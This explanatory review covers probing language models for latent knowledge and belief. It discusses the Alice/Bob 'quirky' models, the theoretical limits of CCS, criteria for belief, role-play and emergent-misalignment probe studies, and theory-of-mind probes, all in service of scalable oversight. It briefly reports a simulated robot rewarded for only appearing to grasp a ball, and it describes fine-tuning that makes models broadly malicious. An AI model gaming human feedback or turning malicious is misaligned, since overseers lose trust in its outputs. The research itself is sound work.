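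Human feedback has already caused this kind of mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. The paper proposes treating such feedback as a judgement about what the person believed had happened. This would help, but researchers would first need a good model of the labellers to work out what they believed.

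### Models that err for one character

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes can recover correct answers from models that give wrong ones. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets to make 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic error when it named Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts "34 + 25 = 69" and rejects "34 + 25 = 59".

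The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's examples and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's examples, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to predict the model's output, but on Bob's examples the two differ. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, the researchers measured success as the share of a gap recovered, here the gap in AUROC between two other probes, which served as the floor and ceiling.

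The researchers set the floor with a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling with one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. They scored both against the correct answers.

The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts reached 0.862, so the correct answer was almost as easy to read there as in Alice's contexts.

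These results depend on the layer. Probes on middle layers usually kept following the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's instead. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer that achieved 95% of the best above-chance AUROC on Alice's examples. If the best layer scored 0.90, for instance, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88. This method needs no labels from Bob's contexts, and nobody would have those labels in practice.

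The probes clearly track something other than the model's output. But because Alice is always right, they may predict what Alice would answer rather than what the model believes. A reverse experiment makes this more plausible. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts did not switch to the model's output in Alice's contexts. The models may therefore represent both characters' answers whichever one the prompt names, in which case the labels would determine which character's answers a probe finds.

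Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the probes' outputs across layers, without classifying answers as true or false. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. This may overstate how well it detects wrong answers, because the best detectors still scored between 0.83 and 0.90 on three datasets where Bob's errors had been hard for the models to learn. The detectors may have been partly detecting Bob's name.

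### Does training without labels help?

Human labels can teach a probe to copy human opinion, so one response is to train without them. Burns, who led the 2022 study of CCS, has argued that unsupervised methods are more likely to keep working once models know more than people. A method that never uses human answers treats questions people can answer the same way as questions they can't, so success on the first kind is some evidence that it will work on the second.

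Burns also expected a model to have only a few features that behave like truth, such as its own belief and what a person would say, so researchers could find them all and then pick out the model's belief. On questions nobody can answer, for example, the feature for human opinion should indicate uncertainty, while the feature for the model's belief might indicate confidence. This test fails when people are confident and wrong, as they would be about the perfect fake video.

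Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss can't single out truth. Take any yes-no feature g of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and set p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g. The loss is

(g − (1 − (1 − g)))² + min(g, 1 − g)² = 0

The first term cancels, and the second is zero because either g or 1 − g is zero. A probe that counts letters therefore has the lowest possible loss.

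A second theorem covers probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1. Replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ reverses a probe's answer to a question. Doing this on selected questions can produce any set of answers without changing the loss. The theorem uses a symmetrical version of the loss because the original favours low probabilities. For example, changing p⁺ from 0.9 to 0.1 and p⁻ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02.

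Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes need not be linear and that training need not find them. They therefore tested what CCS, PCA and a clustering method learn in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters:

- **Random words.** They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. PCA and clustering learned to detect the word instead of the review's sentiment. So did many CCS probes, depending on the random starting point.
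- **A stated opinion.** When the prompt included Alice's randomly chosen opinion of the review, all three methods predicted her opinion and not the sentiment.
- **An implied opinion.** In the examples shown to the model, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would give. The other methods mostly still predicted the correct one.

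The second result has a simpler explanation, which the researchers acknowledge. The prompt contained both Alice's opinion and the answer from the contrast pair, so the probes may have detected whether the two words matched, without representing anyone's belief. The third result is harder to explain this way, because Alice had not yet given an opinion on the text in question.

Supervised logistic regression worked well in all these experiments. The added words and opinions were random, so the probe learned from the labels to ignore them, as also happened with the professor's opinion in the tests by Canavan and colleagues. Labels can therefore rule out many irrelevant features, but not a human simulator that matches every label.

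Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that a model has only a few truth-like features, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps it predict text. In principle, a model could have a huge number of these features. Suppose it has one coordinate for each of 20 facts, which is +1 if the text asserts the fact, −1 if the text denies it and 0 otherwise. Any direction with weights of +1 or −1 gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. There are over a million such directions, and only one gives +1 to every true statement.

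The quirky models allow a direct comparison of methods. The table gives the share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions:

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| Mean difference on contrast pairs | 72% | – |
| Logistic regression on ordinary prompts | 68% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 54% | 36% |

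CCS and PCA did worse than the supervised probes on the same questions. They need no labels, so they could also use Bob's questions and the hard ones, but this made them much worse. At 15%, CCS had an AUROC of about 0.58. The extra data may have made differences between the characters or question types more prominent than truth.

One advantage of CCS and PCA was that they rarely switched to following the model's output. Their performance on Alice's questions was a good guide to their performance on Bob's, while supervised probes were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues suggest looking for a supervised method that shares this tendency.

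### What would make an internal state a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a language model could have beliefs even if it is trained only to predict the next token. They say that sceptics who deny this confuse what training rewards with how a model earns the reward. Evolution rewards reproduction rather than truth, yet people track the truth in many situations because it is useful. Models might do the same, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

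They propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, most of the beliefs we read from it are true.
- **Coherence.** Rewording a statement doesn't change the belief, negating it reverses the belief, and the same method works on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
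- **Uniformity.** One way of reading the representation works across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model draws on the representation to decide what to output.

A probe's test score is mainly evidence of accuracy, and accuracy alone can't identify a belief. Researchers have to test on settled questions, where "true", "true and easy to check online" and "believed by most Westerners" usually apply to the same statements. Coherence alone doesn't help much either, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, made this objection to CCS.

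Use is the hardest condition to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, this suggests it was using the belief. But beliefs guide behaviour only in combination with goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would act on them differently.

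The accuracy condition is also a problem when a model has false beliefs. A company could train a model on text that consistently names the wrong capital for every country, so that the model gives these answers, reasons from them and has no other view. A probe that read the model's beliefs about capitals perfectly would score zero against correct labels. Supervised training on the same statements with correct labels would reverse the probe's direction. The resulting probe would score perfectly but be wrong about the model's belief every time.

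Herrmann and Levinstein avoid part of this problem by requiring accuracy only on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. They suggest that once a method reads those beliefs reliably, researchers can use it to find false beliefs elsewhere. They reject the alternative of requiring that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, mainly because that would be hard to test. They accept that this alternative might suit models trained on specially chosen data, like the one with the wrong capitals.

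Even this approach assumes that the probe works the same way whether the model is right or wrong. A probe that tracks the truth and a probe that tracks the model's belief agree wherever the model is right. If they disagree about a popular myth, the first will match the labels better. Evidence that the model uses the representation found by the second could still favour that probe, for example if changing the representation also changed the model's mistaken answers and the conclusions it draws from them.

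Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions with linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts. The evidence on use is weaker than it sounds because it comes from steering (see the section on causal tests).

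### Belief, plausibility or persona

Role-play can test this because it changes what a model says about familiar facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have believed that an invisible "aether" transmits light waves.

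The researchers trained linear truth probes on ordinary true and false statements, then scaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. If the probes followed the character's beliefs, the character's false beliefs should score close to 1 during role-play. The researchers also had the model assert false claims, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and separately tested whether it would reason from those claims.

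They compared three kinds of training. The first used 300 answers written in character. The second, Open Character Training, also trained the model to prefer answers that fit the character's worldview and to describe itself in character. The third produced "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, becomes malicious more generally. For this last group, the researchers used statements on other topics, and the probe score below is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise people responsible for them. Results for Llama were as follows:

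| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 0.12 figure is only roughly comparable with the other two, because the paper also describes it as the difference between the changes for the two kinds of false statement.

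After training on answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe score hardly moved. The model also usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged. The probe was therefore not simply measuring what the model would say in that role. The score rose more after the other two kinds of training, when the model was also much more willing to defend and use the claims. We would expect this if the probe partly tracks belief.

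It is harder to rule out that the probe measures plausibility. After training on answers in character, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average. Subtracting the rise of 0.05 suggests they already scored about 0.38 before any role-play, well above an average false statement. The model may half-believe in the aether, or the probe may respond to how often similar claims appear in serious writing. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

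Role-play did lower the probe's scores for most statements, but it lowered them much less for false statements the character believed than for false statements the character would have rejected. Putting facts about the character's life in the prompt also produced a gap of 0.88 between these two groups on Llama's raw probe scale. The gap was 0.67 with facts about other characters and 0.33 with neutral facts, so most of the effect on Llama didn't depend on the particular character. On Qwen, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

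The researchers also trained a probe to tell the two kinds of false statement apart. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's (cosine similarity −0.003), which they take as evidence that the truth probe wasn't detecting what the character would endorse. This evidence is weak, because probes with orthogonal directions can still detect the same feature, as the series of CCS probes in the section on causal tests showed.

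The researchers trained a new truth probe on the fine-tuned model, using the same human labels. This could hide a change in belief. If the model had come to accept some of the false statements in the probe's training data, the labels would still train the new probe to classify them as false. For emergent misalignment, however, the original probe showed at least as large a rise as the new one did, so the result doesn't depend on the new probe.

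### Is there a single belief to find?

A model can represent several points of view at once. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories in which a character may or may not notice a change. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. They trained linear probes on the model's attention heads with two sets of labels for statements about the milk, one for what was true in the story and one for what Noor believed.

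Many attention heads encoded what was true. A smaller group in the middle layers also encoded what the character believed, which probes could read with over 80% accuracy. If the character, Noor, sees the swap, the labels for the truth and for her belief are the same, so a probe trained only on such stories could learn either one. If she doesn't see it, the labels differ, so training on these stories can teach the probe which one to track. Researchers can write such stories because they know what happened and what Noor saw, but they can't do this for questions beyond human knowledge.

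Changing these activations also changed the model's answers. Mistral correctly answered 33% of questions about characters with false beliefs. Steering towards the combination "the character believes it, but it is false" raised this to 66%, while steering in a random direction had no effect. Steering towards this combination also lowered accuracy on characters with true beliefs from 95% to 85%.

A sceptic could conclude that a model contains many points of view and that none of them is its own. Accuracy in the story labels doesn't settle this, since an all-knowing narrator is also a point of view. Similarly, Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of belief for a probe to find. They also accept that there may be no representation that meets their conditions, in which case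 they think talk of beliefs would not be very useful.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, describe a weaker kind of belief. Models in their study behaved as if they gave some attributes of the options more weight than others, but had only a limited ability to say which attributes drove their decisions. Patterns like these can help predict a model's choices, but they don't show that it has a settled view of the world.

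Behaviour alone can't show which beliefs a model has either. As Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, any behaviour makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. Wilder therefore argues that we need a standard for what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances. We could then test claims about belief, but different standards may lead us to attribute different beliefs to the same model.

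A probe can be useful for some purposes without reading the model's beliefs. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe no more accurate than people can still help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose people and a probe are each wrong on 20% of yes-no questions, independently of each other. The probe will then disagree with people on 80% of the questions they get wrong, and people can use the disagreements to decide which answers to recheck. A perfect human simulator would make the same mistakes as people, so it would never alert them to any.
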